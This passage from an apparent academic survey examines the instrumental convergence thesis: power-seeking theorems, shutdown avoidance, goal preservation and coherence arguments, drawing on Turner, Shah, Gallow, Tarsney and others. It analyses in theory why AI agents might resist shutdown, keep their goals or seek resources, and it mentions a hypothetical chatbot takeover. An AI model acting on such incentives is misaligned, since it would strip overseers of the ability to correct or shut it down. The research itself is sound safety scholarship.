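Driving on always reduces POWER, yet most reward functions favour it at each of the first three places. Turner replied that most reward functions still favour stopping somewhere before the last place. That is true of 80% of them, and it is what the theorem about avoiding shutdown implies. Turner also explained that the example violates the condition that the two choices lead to separate sets of outcomes, because a car that stays at the first place can still drive on later. Turner agreed that the paper should have explained this better.

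Options are useful to these agents only because they will eventually take one, and taking one often means losing the others. The same issue came up after Turner and colleagues suggested that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase, because it can do more things if the vase is intact. A commenter pointed out that if we swap "broken" and "intact" in every state, each reward function that favours an intact vase becomes one that favours a broken vase, so there are equally many of each. Turner then said the claim should have been that most agents won't break the vase immediately, which leaves open whether they break it later.

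Randomness can stop the theorems from applying, as it did with the raffle tickets. If one of the ghosts in Pac-Man moves at random and the state includes the ghosts' positions, running into a ghost immediately leads to one certain final state, while every way of surviving leaves the final state uncertain.

Most reward functions still favour survival, but randomness can make that majority much smaller. Suppose Pac-Man has ten ways to play on, each with its own hundred equally likely endings, and the value of every ending is uniformly random between 0 and 1. The average over a hundred endings is nearly always close to 0.5, and the best of the ten averages is typically only about 0.54. Immediate death is a single ending with a random value, so it beats the best average in about 46% of cases. If each way of playing on led to a single certain ending, death would be the best option in only 9% of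 cases.

Another commenter described a game with T steps, in which the agent decides at each step whether to quit or continue. There are T possible goals, each of which gives a reward for quitting at one particular step and nothing otherwise. If T is one million, quitting at the first step is optimal for only one goal. But half of the goals require quitting by step 500,000, and 99% require it by step 990,000. Continuing at the first step is therefore optimal for nearly all the goals, even though every goal eventually requires quitting.

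The commenter's main point was that developers who want an agent that quits at step 436 can reward it for doing so. The 999,564 goals that favour quitting later don't make this agent any harder to train, as long as training gives it the goal that the developers reward.

### What counts as one outcome

The same commenter observed that a room with a few extra atoms has vastly more possible states than the same room without them. If we count each arrangement of atoms as a separate outcome with its own independent value, most goals favour the room with the extra atoms, even though nobody would expect an agent to prefer it for that reason.

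Suppose an agent can either shut down or go to one of two rooms and stay there. If each goal assigns independent random values to these three outcomes, one-third of goals favour shutdown. Now suppose the agent can also set three lights on a control panel before it shuts down, and the lights stay that way for ever. There are eight ways to set them, so shutdown leads to eight possible outcomes and the rooms to two, and 80% of goals favour shutdown. If the agent can also set the lights before going to a room, the rooms lead to sixteen possible outcomes, and the share of goals that favour shutdown is one-third again.

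Levene and Fenner had to make a choice of this kind in their chess model, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position. They gave each line of play its own random score, so a position that the program can reach in two ways has two chances of getting a high score. It would have only one chance if each position had a single score.

Thorstad uses the ambiguity and the theorems of Turner and colleagues to argue against their conclusion. In the example with the two rooms, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states in which the agent can get from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the futures available in either room, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

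Dreamland doesn't have to be very large to have a good chance of containing the best place to stay. Outside it, the agent can stay forever in any of three corners. If we ignore alternating between the two corners on the left, a Dreamland with n states contains the best place to stay with probability n/(n + 3). That is 25% for one state, which is the original shutdown case, 50% for three and 97% for ninety-seven.

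Thorstad argues that this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then the danger is easy to avoid, because developers could teach their agents about Dreamland. They could instead say that a sophisticated agent would realise that the states in Dreamland are much the same, and would value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but points out that it undermines the original argument. If an agent treats a large network of states much like a single shutdown state, then the fact that shutdown is a single state shows little about whether the agent will avoid it.

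The first half of the dilemma is less convincing, because nothing in the model can disturb an agent once it is in Dreamland. A real agent would still be running on a computer that somebody could switch off, so it might want to secure the computer before entering Dreamland. The second half is harder to answer. One could reply that the outcomes of survival differ in ways an agent is likely to care about, whereas the states in Dreamland don't. That may well be true, but counting states provides no evidence about which differences matter to agents.

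Another of Thorstad's examples shows the same problem with a human agent. Thorstad can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. There are two ways to assign these values to the outcomes, and robbery has the higher value in one of them. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values, and a crime has the highest value in 18 of them. Adding these options raises the share of assignments that rank a crime highest from 50% to 75% without putting the old lady in any more danger.

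### Who draws up the list of states

The theorems depend only on how the states connect, so renaming the states makes no difference, but splitting or merging them does. Turner and one of the commenters argued about this at length, starting with an imaginary chatbot whose messages appear at a fixed place in an Earth-like world, whatever happens there. The commenter thought the chatbot might well send messages that led to a takeover of the world, for example to maximise payments from a customer. Turner replied that nothing in this world could increase or reduce the chatbot's ability to send messages. It would have just as many possible sequences of messages after a takeover as after anything else, so most goals wouldn't favour a takeover, even if the customer-payments goal did.

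The commenter responded that the same move works in any environment if one adds a device that records every command the agent issues. Suppose the agent has two possible commands and ten steps left, and the device keeps recording after shutdown. Then 1,024 records are possible whether or not the agent shuts down. If each record counts as a separate outcome, most goals may no longer favor avoiding shutdown. The commenter found this absurd because a recorder that affects nothing else surely can't determine whether the instrumental convergence thesis applies.

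Turner accepted that the majority disappears if goals can depend on the records in arbitrary ways. But the reward functions from the original environment don't depend on the records, and they favour avoiding shutdown as often as before. Turner also thought the device was unrealistic, since a security camera can't film the actions of an agent that no longer exists. The commenter answered that the agent might still exist and issue commands while its robot body was sealed in a box, unable to affect anything outside. The physical environment is the same whether or not an agent cares about the records, so the environment alone doesn't determine how many outcomes there are.

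The commenter who proposed the T-step game pointed out that a neural network of fixed size can represent only a limited range of reward functions, and that adding states to a model of the world doesn't widen this range. The theorems might therefore not carry over in the same form. Someone else replied that the theorems require only some inputs that the network never saw in training, such as new images, because one could still swap the rewards for those. The first commenter agreed that a similar theorem might hold, but noted that its strength would still depend on how many states the modeller had counted as final.

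When the chatbot's inventor asked why proving theorems about this particular set of environments was useful, Turner compared the question to asking why someone had bought a hammer they already used every day. Turner's examples included tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and SafeLife, a game in which an agent can destroy patterns of green cells. The rules of these games specify the states, but an office building has no such rules.

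## Goals about states, observations or whole histories

Even with an agreed list of states, we still have to decide what a goal can depend on. One agent might care only about how things end up, another about everything it sees along the way, and a third about its own actions too. Turner compared these kinds of goals in a blog post about an agent that flips pixels. The environment stays essentially the same, but the share of goals that favour a particular safe first move over a deadly one ranges from one half to almost all, depending on the kind of goal.

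### Flipping pixels

Turner's agent looks at a black-and-white image through a webcam. At each of 50 steps, it chooses one pixel to flip. If it flips the first pixel on its first step, it "dies", meaning that its later actions have no effect on what it sees. Otherwise, it can keep changing the image until the end.

Suppose the agent's goals concern observation histories, so its utility function gives a number to each possible sequence of images. If the image has 100 × 100 pixels, the agent has 10,000 options at every step. If it starts with the first pixel, only one sequence of images can follow. If it starts with the second, it has 49 free choices left, and each series of choices produces a different sequence of images, for a total of 10,000^49, or 10^196. The swapping argument for the fruit works here too, so in every orbit, at least 10^196/(10^196 + 1) of the shuffled versions rate starting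 with the second pixel at least as highly as starting with the first.

To convey the size of this majority, Turner imagined choosing an atom in the universe and then picking one at random. Picking the same atom is about 10^117 times more likely than drawing a goal that favours dying. As a reader pointed out, this comparison assumes a uniform distribution over goals, an assumption the theorem doesn't make.

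The argument also works if the agent survives but has fewer options. Suppose that starting with the first pixel leaves it able to flip only two of the pixels from then on. It can still produce 2^49 sequences of images, or about 560 trillion, but more than 10^181 copies of that set fit into the 10^196 sequences it could otherwise produce. Under almost all versions, starting with the second pixel is still better.

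Now suppose the goals are reward functions over states, as in the theorems of Turner and colleagues, and the agent cares about its long-run average reward. The final image alone determines this average, because Turner treats it as a state in which the agent stays forever. If the image has only 2 × 2 pixels, an agent that starts with the second pixel can produce 4^49 (about 3 × 10^29) sequences of images, but Turner counts only 16 possible final images. (There are only 8 if the agent has to flip a pixel at every step, because after 50 flips an even number of pixels always differ from the original image.) The guaranteed majority for survival therefore falls from about 10^29:1 to 16:1.

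Turner concluded that a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous than a random reward function, at least for an ideal agent. But the difference is noticeable only for tiny images. With 100 × 100 pixels, the agent can still reach roughly 10^133 final images, and a majority of 10^133 to 1 is in practice no different from one of 10^196 to 1.

The majority disappears if goals can also depend on the agent's own actions. The outcomes are then action-observation histories, which include what the agent did as well as what it saw. A dead agent in this example still chooses a pixel at each step, although nothing happens to the image. It therefore has just as many possible histories as a living one. These are the figures for the 2 × 2 image:

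| What goals can depend on | Outcomes after starting with the first pixel | Outcomes after starting with the second pixel | Versions that favour the second pixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The final image | 1 | 16 | At least 94% |
| All the images | 1 | 3 × 10^29 | All but about 1 in 3 × 10^29 |
| All the images and actions | 3 × 10^29 | 3 × 10^29 | 50%, ignoring ties |

### Swapping the two branches

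A smaller example shows why the last row is an even split. With two pixels and two steps, the agent can flip 1 then 1, 1 then 2, 2 then 1, or 2 then 2, and it dies if it flips pixel 1 first. If its goal gives these histories the values 9, 4, 7 and 2, it will flip 1 then 1 and die. Swapping the values of "1 then 1" and "2 then 1", and those of "1 then 2" and "2 then 2", gives 7, 2, 9 and 4, so the agent flips 2 then 1 and survives.

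The same method works for any number of pixels and steps, as long as the environment is deterministic and the agent always has the same number of actions:

1. Pair each history that starts with the first pixel with the one that starts with the second pixel and continues with the same actions. No history is left over, because both branches have the same number.
2. Swap the values within every pair. The best value on each branch moves to the other branch, so a version that strictly favours the first pixel becomes one that strictly favours the second.
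3. Swap again, and the original version comes back. Two different versions therefore can't turn into the same one, and the method works just as well in the other direction.

So in every orbit, exactly as many versions favour the first pixel as favour the second.

If goals can't depend on actions, the proof fails at the second step. In the small example, "1 then 1" and "1 then 2" look identical to the agent, so they must have the same value, but the swap would require that value to be both 7 and 2. That leaves three outcomes, one for death and two for survival, and at least two-thirds of versions favour survival, as they favoured the second box of fruit.

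Because the versions split evenly between any two actions, each of the four pixels is the best one to start with in a quarter of them. Three of the pixels are safe, so three-quarters of the versions favour survival. If only one pixel were safe, only a quarter would favour it. Agents with random goals of this kind survive exactly as often as agents that choose pixels at random, and Turner described their behaviour as "random twitching". If the goals concerned only the images, nearly all versions would favour the safe pixel even if the other three were deadly.

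Letting goals depend on more things can therefore raise or lower the share. If goals depend on all the images instead of only the final one, they can distinguish many more ways of living, but there is still only one way of being dead. If they also depend on actions, they can distinguish as many ways of being dead as of living.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Goals about whole histories also pose a problem for a popular argument that advanced AI systems will pursue convergent subgoals. The argument starts with the usual defence of expected-utility maximisation, which is that an advanced system will have consistent, or "coherent", preferences in order to avoid exploitation, and so will maximise expected utility. It then concludes that the system will seek resources and resist shutdown. In 2018 the AI researcher Shah objected to this last step.

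We can list what any agent does after every possible history. The agent maximises the utility function that gives one point for each action that matches the list and zero for any other action. Over 50 steps it scores 50 points, the maximum. One of Shah's examples was a robot that constantly twitches. It gets a perfect score on the function that rewards those twitches, but it doesn't seek resources. Nobody can exploit it either, because it would count nothing as a loss.

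*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs Shah's argument that maximising some utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed. The comment accepts this but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. *Against Instrumental Convergence*, another forum post, makes a point similar to Shah's. It grants that every agent may maximise some utility function, but describes such functions as "merely encodings of the agent's decision algorithm", no simpler than the agent itself.

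Shah's construction shows that for any behaviour, at least one utility function fits it, but not how many do. Similarly, some utility functions over observation histories favour flipping the first pixel, but almost all favour flipping the second. The even split also depends on the swap.

The AI researcher Ngo asked what a coherent agent's preferences are about. Suppose someone pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If this traveller's preferences concern states, the trip wasted $150. If they concern trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions, the traveller may simply like travelling in a loop. Any observable sequence of actions fits some preference over trajectories, so if such preferences are allowed, no observation could show that an agent is incoherent.

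Ngo didn't think that limiting preferences to states would solve the problem, because some sensible goals concern trajectories. For example, an author might want at least one person to read a certain book in each of the next thousand years. Afterward, the world may contain no evidence of whether this happened.

Adding up rewards for individual states doesn't capture every goal either. Suppose Ana has two free evenings and wants to spend one at the theatre and one at the cinema, in either order. Let the theatre be worth T and the cinema C, with the second evening discounted by γ. The two mixed plans are worth T + γC and C + γT, and the two repetitive plans are worth T + γT and C + γC. Each pair adds up to (1 + γ)(T + C), so the mixed plans can't both be better than both repetitive ones. We could fix this by including in the state where Ana went the night before, but that would change the list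 of states.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The agent can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back up. The paper assigns the agent's possible routes utilities that look reasonable, but no fixed rewards for the three paths can reproduce them. Some researchers nevertheless hold that maximising a sum of rewards can represent any goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues) sets out to specify exactly what a goal has to be like for this to be true.

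Ngo argued that even if preferences are about states, it is hard to show that an agent is incoherent, because an agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without contradicting itself. Turner replied that such cases are exceptional, since under any continuous distribution, reward functions with more than one optimal trajectory have probability zero. But Ngo also argued that strange enough beliefs can justify almost any action, and that a traveller never returns to quite the same state, if only because they remember the trip.

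### Whether advanced agents have to be coherent

The philosophers Thornley and Bales criticise an earlier step in the argument, from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley reviews the theorems people usually cite for this step. The best known is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which doesn't mention exploitation and states that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms.

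One of the axioms, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If the extra dollar doesn't create a preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

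A trader might try to exploit this person by offering the album for the egg, and then offering the egg back, minus a dollar, for the album. The person has no preference against either trade, but making both would cost them a dollar. Thornley answers that they can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Once they have given up the egg, they keep the album rather than take the egg back with a dollar missing. As long as they know which trades are coming and can plan ahead, this policy never makes them act against their preferences.

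Thornley holds that an agent with incomplete preferences can't be represented as an expected-utility maximiser, while Shah holds that any agent can. These claims are compatible because they concern utility functions over different outcomes. No utility function over eggs, albums and dollars captures the person's preferences, but one over complete histories can reproduce their behaviour, because it can treat an egg they always had differently from an egg they gave away and bought back.

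Bales (2025) points out that nobody has found an exploitation argument for continuity, another of the four axioms. Bales also doubts that advanced systems will be immune to exploitation, because immunity has drawbacks and may bring little benefit. Suppose three company directors rank three plans in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A trader could in theory exploit this, but plenty of boards decide by majority vote and do well in competitive markets. Bales agrees with Shah that even if an advanced system did maximise expected utility, we couldn't predict its behaviour without knowing something about its utility function.

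This last criticism is the most serious one for claims about "most goals". Turner and Tadepalli's theorems also cover agents that don't maximise expected utility, so they could hold even if the coherence argument fails. But applying them still requires specifying which outcomes a goal can distinguish.

### Goals about results

A natural reply to Shah is that whole histories are the wrong domain for goals. We attribute a goal to something when a short description of the goal predicts much of its behaviour, and such goals usually concern results in the world. We wouldn't explain the twitching robot by saying that it wants to make exactly those twitches. Shah partly agrees. If an agent explicitly represents its utility function, the function has to be fairly simple, and Shah expects it to lead to goal-directed behaviour most of the time.

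*A simple toy coherence theorem* shows that coherence does rule something out if only the final state has value. For example, suppose an agent in a house with a kitchen, a study and a hall can move from any room to any other at each step, but always stays where it starts. Staying in the kitchen is optimal only if neither of the other rooms is worth more, and the same is true of the study and the hall. So this policy is optimal only if all three rooms are equally valuable, in which case every other policy is optimal too. The post acknowledges that the result depends on giving earlier steps no value. If they could have any value, every policy would be optimal for some non-trivial goal.

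A goal about final states can depend on history if the final state records how the agent got there. Suppose an agent goes to prize room A if it enters a building by the front door and to prize room B if it enters by the side door, although it could reach either room from either door. If only the rooms have value, this behaviour is optimal only if they are equally valuable. But if the final state includes which door the agent used, "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are different states, and the behaviour can be optimal even if no two final states are equally valuable. A commenter on the toy theorem raised this problem. Another commenter observed that the theorem is trivial if no two paths lead to the same state, which is true of any world whose state includes a complete record of its past.

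One proposal is to treat two histories as the same outcome unless some optimisation process in our world is likely to distinguish between them. No such process is likely to distinguish between histories that differ only in the exact order of the robot's twitches, so no utility function over these broader outcomes could single out that order. This makes coherence a real constraint, but the constraint depends on facts about what people and companies care about and what training methods select for.

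Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that agents have an incentive to remove inconsistencies from their preferences, and that selection may favour those that do. This pressure towards coherence could well make an agent that already cares about results pursue them more consistently. But the twitching robot is already consistent, so the pressure gives it no reason to start caring about results.

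The reply to Shah therefore does add a premise, that goals depend only on what the agent sees. Turner's calculation shows that nearly all such goals favour survival in the pixel environment, but it provides no evidence that real agents have them. Shah agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, but points out that this is an empirical fact about people and doesn't follow from the robot's intelligence or coherence. In a later note like the one on *The More Power At Stake*, Turner called the post about pixels correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment".

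The premise also has two parts, and the first doesn't imply the second, because a goal can be compact without concerning results. "Always twitch to the left" is a very compact example. In an online discussion, Turner challenged a critic to write a reward function over states that would make Pac-Man start by circling the level counterclockwise. Such functions exist but are hard to write. If rewards can depend on actions, one only has to list the moves. The claim that goals concern results must therefore rest on something besides compactness, such as what people want AI systems for.

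One defender of coherence arguments replied to Shah that training would eliminate a preference for going round in circles, because agents are usually trained on how things turn out later and circling wastes energy. That is plausible if the training is based on outcomes. But, as another participant answered, this is a separate argument that outcomes are what matter to the agent, and the rest of the case depends on it.

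An agent could also care about both results and actions, like someone who wants to win at chess but not by cheating. Suppose the pixel agent's developers tell it to shut down by starting with the first pixel. It values each sequence of images at a random number between 0 and 1, plus a bonus of b for obeying. If it survives, it can choose from so many sequences that the best is almost certainly worth very nearly 1. If it obeys, it gets the random value of the one remaining sequence plus b, so it prefers to obey if that value is above 1 − b, which has probability b. The agent therefore prefers to survive under 99.9% of these goals at b = 0.001, 70% at b = 0.3, and practically none at b = 1. These percentages are almost the same whether it can choose from 10^29 sequences by surviving or from 10^196.

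## Goals drawn at random from a position of ignorance

The last calculation for the pixel agent assumed that it valued each sequence of images at a random number between 0 and 1. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goal can't check such an assumption, but can try not to favour any outcome over another. Gallow and Tarsney each worked out what this might require and what follows from it. Gallow concluded that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false, while Tarsney thinks there is something importantly right about it. Much of the difference depends on whether an outcome includes the way the agent reached it.

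### Gallow's random desires

Gallow represents an agent's desires with a function that gives each possible world a number. A world is a complete history of everything, as Gallow explained in the online discussion of an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023). An agent can therefore have desires about worlds in which it dies early or never exists. Gallow calls the desires randomly sampled if the observer's probabilities meet three main conditions:

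- Every world has the same expected value, so the observer has no reason to think the agent will like one world more than another.
- The value of each world is as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it.
- The values are independent. Learning how much the agent likes some worlds tells the observer nothing about how much it likes the others.

Gallow described this as the most natural distribution available and invited critics to propose a better one. Several commenters rejected the third condition because they expected an agent to value similar worlds similarly.

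Under these conditions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, whatever their possible consequences. Reflecting all the values around their average shows why. If the average is 5, a world worth 8 becomes worth 2, and a world worth 4 becomes worth 6. Expected utilities are reflected in the same way, so an act with an expected utility of 7 now has one of 3, and every preference between acts is reversed. The reflected desires are exactly as likely as the original ones, so the desires that favour the first act have the same total probability as those that favour the second.

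The second condition matters. Suppose the fruit-picking robot values one fruit at 1 and the other two at 0, with each fruit equally likely to be the favourite. It can choose between a cherry and a gamble with equal chances of a banana and an apple. It prefers the gamble whenever the cherry isn't its favourite, which is two cases out of three. If it instead values one fruit at 0 and the other two at 1, it prefers the cherry in two cases out of three. Neither distribution favours a particular fruit, but in both, a fruit's value can be further from the average on one side than on the other.

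### Small and grand worlds

Suppose an agent can either bring about any world it likes with certainty or choose an uncertain act that might lead to any of them. No desires make the uncertain act better than every other act, because the agent could pick its favourite world. Gallow calls this a small-world decision, meaning that the same world can result from different acts. In a grand-world decision, each world includes the agent's choice, so no world can result from two different acts. An agent might then prefer the uncertain act because it likes not knowing what the future holds. Gallow proves that for every act in a grand-world decision, infinitely many desires make that act uniquely best.

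Gallow argues that real decisions are of the grand kind. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might be able to pause and turn humanity's atoms into something more useful, but we shouldn't rule out in advance that it would prefer to keep calculating.

The case for convergent subgoals is weaker if an agent cares about grand worlds rather than only about prizes. Suppose an agent can keep its current desires and then choose between prizes A and B, or adopt new desires that will make it choose A. If it cares only about the prizes, half of all possible desires favour B, and so favour keeping the desires it has. The other half favour A and are indifferent about the change, so none favour changing. If it cares about grand worlds, getting A with the old desires and getting A with the new ones are different outcomes. The agent then compares getting A with the new desires to the better of the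 two worlds it could reach by keeping its old ones. If the values of these three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, one-third of possible desires favour changing.

Two-thirds still favour keeping current desires, and Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But he notes that this is only a bias against changing desires. An agent that dies hasn't changed its desires, so the result doesn't imply that it will try to survive. The calculation also assumes that the agent judges the change by the desires it has now. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

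### Leaving less to chance

With three or more acts, an agent with random desires can favour some of them even though it is equally likely to prefer either act in any pair. To show this, Gallow assumes that the value of each world follows the same normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The expected utility of an act A is then also normally distributed, with the same average for every act but a standard deviation of

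σ · √(sum over worlds of P(world, given A)²)

The square root is 1 if the act leads to one world for certain, and it is smaller if the probability is spread over more worlds. This is because an average of several random values usually lies closer to the middle than a single value does. In Gallow's illustration, the chances of choosing three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%. The following acts give those figures:

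| The act leads to | Square root | Best of the three | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One world for certain | 1 | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| Either of two worlds, equally likely | 0.71 | 33% | 34% | 33% |
| Any of four worlds, equally likely | 0.5 | 29% | 42% | 29% |

The certain act is more often the best and more often the worst. An agent chooses only the best act, so its choice doesn't depend on how bad the others are.

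This effect has a limit. Gallow proves that in a grand-world decision with n acts, the agent chooses each act with probability at least 1/2^(n−1), a minimum of 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. An act beats any one alternative with probability 1/2, and if it has already beaten some of them, it beats the next with probability at least 1/2. Multiplying these probabilities over the n−1 alternatives gives the minimum. An act's probability is close to this minimum if its consequences are so uncertain that its expected utility is always about average, because the agent then chooses it only if every other act is below average.

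Gallow doesn't think the items on Bostrom's list generally leave less to chance. An agent that enhances its own mind may find it harder to predict its later actions. A world without humans might be more predictable, but a plan to get rid of them would depend on how they responded. Gallow also stresses that a "bias" towards an act means only that its probability is above 1/n, which can still be tiny. Someone asked to pick a number between one and one billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to pick either.

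### Whole plans and first steps

Most convergent subgoals are useful because of what they let an agent do later, so they matter mainly in decisions with several steps. Gallow considers two kinds of agent. A resolute agent picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will choose later and takes that as given when it chooses its first step. In one of Gallow's examples, a sophisticated agent gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning something that would make it abandon a profitable plan. It expects to end up with 9 paperclips, while a resolute agent follows the plan and expects 99.

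Both kinds of agent tend to favour first steps that lead to more choices. Suppose an agent sees a different prize on each of ten days and can take only one. If the prizes' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, the first prize has a 10% chance of being the best, so the agent has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day. The resolute agent waits because nine of its ten plans begin with waiting, while the sophisticated agent waits because it compares the first prize with the best of the other nine.

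A commenter on the draft argued that Gallow's result about pairs of acts was the wrong one to apply to plans. The commenter imagined an agent with a million steps in which to change the world. It could make a million small edits, or improve its technology first and then make 999,999 larger edits. A particular plan of the first kind may be as likely to be preferred as a particular plan of the second kind, and yet almost all of the best plans could begin with improving technology. Instrumental convergence is a claim about how the best plans begin, not about which of two particular plans is more likely to be preferred.

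This distinction is correct, and Gallow's own prize example illustrates it. The agent is as likely to prefer "take the first prize" as "wait and take the second", but it will probably wait. For the same reason, even if a given plan for self-preservation has even odds of being preferred to any other plan, that shows very little about whether an agent will protect itself.

The commenter's claim about technology, however, needs a further assumption. In the example, better technology makes each edit larger but doesn't give the agent more edits to choose from. If the value of each whole history were independent of the others, improving technology would be no more popular than any other first step, as with the pixel agent whose goals could depend on its own actions. It becomes more popular only if the agent values similar states similarly, because reaching distant states then gives it a better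 chance of finding a very good one. The commenter acknowledged that the result depended on the distribution of desires.

Gallow had earlier replied to a rougher version of the technology example by pointing to two competing biases. Plans that begin by gaining power may be more numerous, but they may also leave more to chance, and Gallow did not know which bias would be stronger. The commenter then specified a deterministic environment with a fixed number of actions, so that neither bias would apply. In other decisions, either bias can be stronger. Suppose step A leads to a choice between two certain outcomes, while step B leads to a choice among three plans whose consequences are so uncertain that their expected utilities are always about average. Three of the five plans begin with B, but A is better unless both of its outcomes are below average, so A is better in nearly 75% of cases.

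A bias towards having more choices can make an agent more likely to risk death. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again, up to a set limit. Suppose the value of each possible history is an independent draw from the same normal distribution. If the agent can play at most once, it plays with probability 50%. If it can play up to twice, the probability that it plays at least once rises to about 64%, because two of the three possible plans now begin with pulling the trigger.

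This result depends on treating a history in which the agent shoots itself as just as likely to be valuable as any other. Gallow's conditions imply this, but it leaves out the usual reason to expect an agent to avoid death, which is that it could do something useful with the rest of its life.

### Tarsney's random agents

Tarsney allows different acts to lead to the same final outcome and assumes less about how an agent's values are distributed. There must be a finite number of outcomes, and at least three. The agent's utility function comes from a distribution that meets three conditions:

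- It is symmetric, so shuffling the values between outcomes doesn't change how likely they are.
- It is regular, which means that it doesn't rule out any region of the goal space. Every region with some volume gets some probability.
- It gives zero probability to complete indifference, because an agent that values all outcomes equally has no goals to speak of.

Tarsney doesn't assume that values are independent, or that they are as likely to be above average as below. If two options are equally good, the agent picks between them at random.

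Tarsney then looks for rankings of situations that predict what such an agent will do. Suppose the agent has to choose between two actions, one of which leads to a higher-ranked situation. The ranking is weakly convergent if, under every distribution that meets the three conditions, the agent is at least as likely to choose that action as the other. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose that action under every such distribution, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

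What an agent can do in a situation amounts to a set of lotteries that it can choose from, where a lottery gives each final outcome a probability. The agent can also mix lotteries, for example by flipping a coin. Tarsney considers four ways in which situation X might give an agent more power than situation Y:

| Power relation | X has more power than Y if | Convergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y does, and others too | Strict |
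| Interiority | Y's lotteries all lie inside X's set, with none on its edge | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | X offers a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries, and others too | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of Y's lotteries lies inside X's set, with none on its edge | Strict |

As an example of inclusion, suppose the robot can go to a table with only a cherry or to one with a cherry and a banana. If it prefers the banana, it goes to the second table. If it prefers the cherry, it picks a table at random. If the two preferences are equally likely and there are no ties between the fruits, it goes to the second table with probability 75%. In general, a set that contains another is never worse. A standard theorem in geometry also guarantees that each extra lottery is strictly better than everything in the smaller set for some utility function, and for all those close enough to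 it. Regularity gives these functions a positive probability.

To illustrate interiority, suppose the robot gets the fruit it reaches for with probability 50%, and each of the other two with probability 25%. With a ladder, these figures become 80% and 10%. Whatever lottery the robot would choose without the ladder, the ladder lets it shift a little probability from a fruit it likes less to one it likes more. A robot that isn't indifferent between all the fruits will therefore always take the ladder if doing so has no downside.

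The agent will even run some risk to get the ladder. If it values the fruits at 10, 5 and 0, its expected utility is 6.25 without the ladder and 8.5 with it, so it would accept up to a 26% chance of ending up with only its least favourite fruit.

Permuted inclusion resembles the condition that Turner and colleagues used, and the same swapping argument shows that it is weakly convergent. But the extra lotteries don't always help, as Tarsney shows with an example that we can put in terms of fruit:

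| Option | Cherry | Banana | Apple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First option | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Second option, first gamble | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Second option, second gamble | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping the cherry and the banana turns the first option into one of the two gambles that the second option offers, so the second option has more power in this sense. But the robot chooses the first whenever it prefers cherries to bananas and the second whenever it prefers bananas, so it is equally likely to choose either.

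Under permuted interiority, X's extra lotteries surround the relabelled copy of Y's lotteries on every side, which breaks the tie. If a utility function rates Y's lotteries and the copy equally, X therefore contains a lottery better than any in Y or the copy. The same is true if the function rates Y very slightly above the copy. Such a function favours X, although it would favour Y if X offered only the copy. By regularity, these functions have a positive probability, so X is more likely to be chosen overall.

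A robot still isn't certain to choose X. For example, suppose Y is a fixed lottery with a 60% chance of a cherry and a 20% chance of each of two other fruits, while X allows any lottery in which the chance of a cherry is at most 50%. A robot that values only cherries chooses Y.

Tarsney thinks that several familiar subgoals increase power in these senses. If an agent could survive and do nothing, with the same consequences as dying, then survival offers everything that death does. Free information never removes an option, since the agent can ignore it. Money, energy and computing power may work like the ladder, although Tarsney considers this case more tenuous. These examples are all somewhat idealised, because most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

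### Choices that can't be ranked

The four relations leave many pairs of situations unranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking is even weakly convergent if the rank differences are also meant to be strictly convergent. This includes any ranking that fills the gaps with a number measuring the power of every situation, such as the average, across all possible sets of outcomes, of the highest probability the agent could give each set.

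The proof uses a choice between two kinds of power. Suppose there are ten outcomes. The agent can remove one of them, which leaves each of the other nine with a probability of 1/9. Or it can boost one of them to a probability of 3/12, which leaves each of the others at 1/12. The better choice depends on how easy the agent is to please:

| Agent | Expected utility if it removes an outcome | Expected utility if it boosts an outcome |
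| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 ≈ 0.917 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 | 3/12 = 0.25 |

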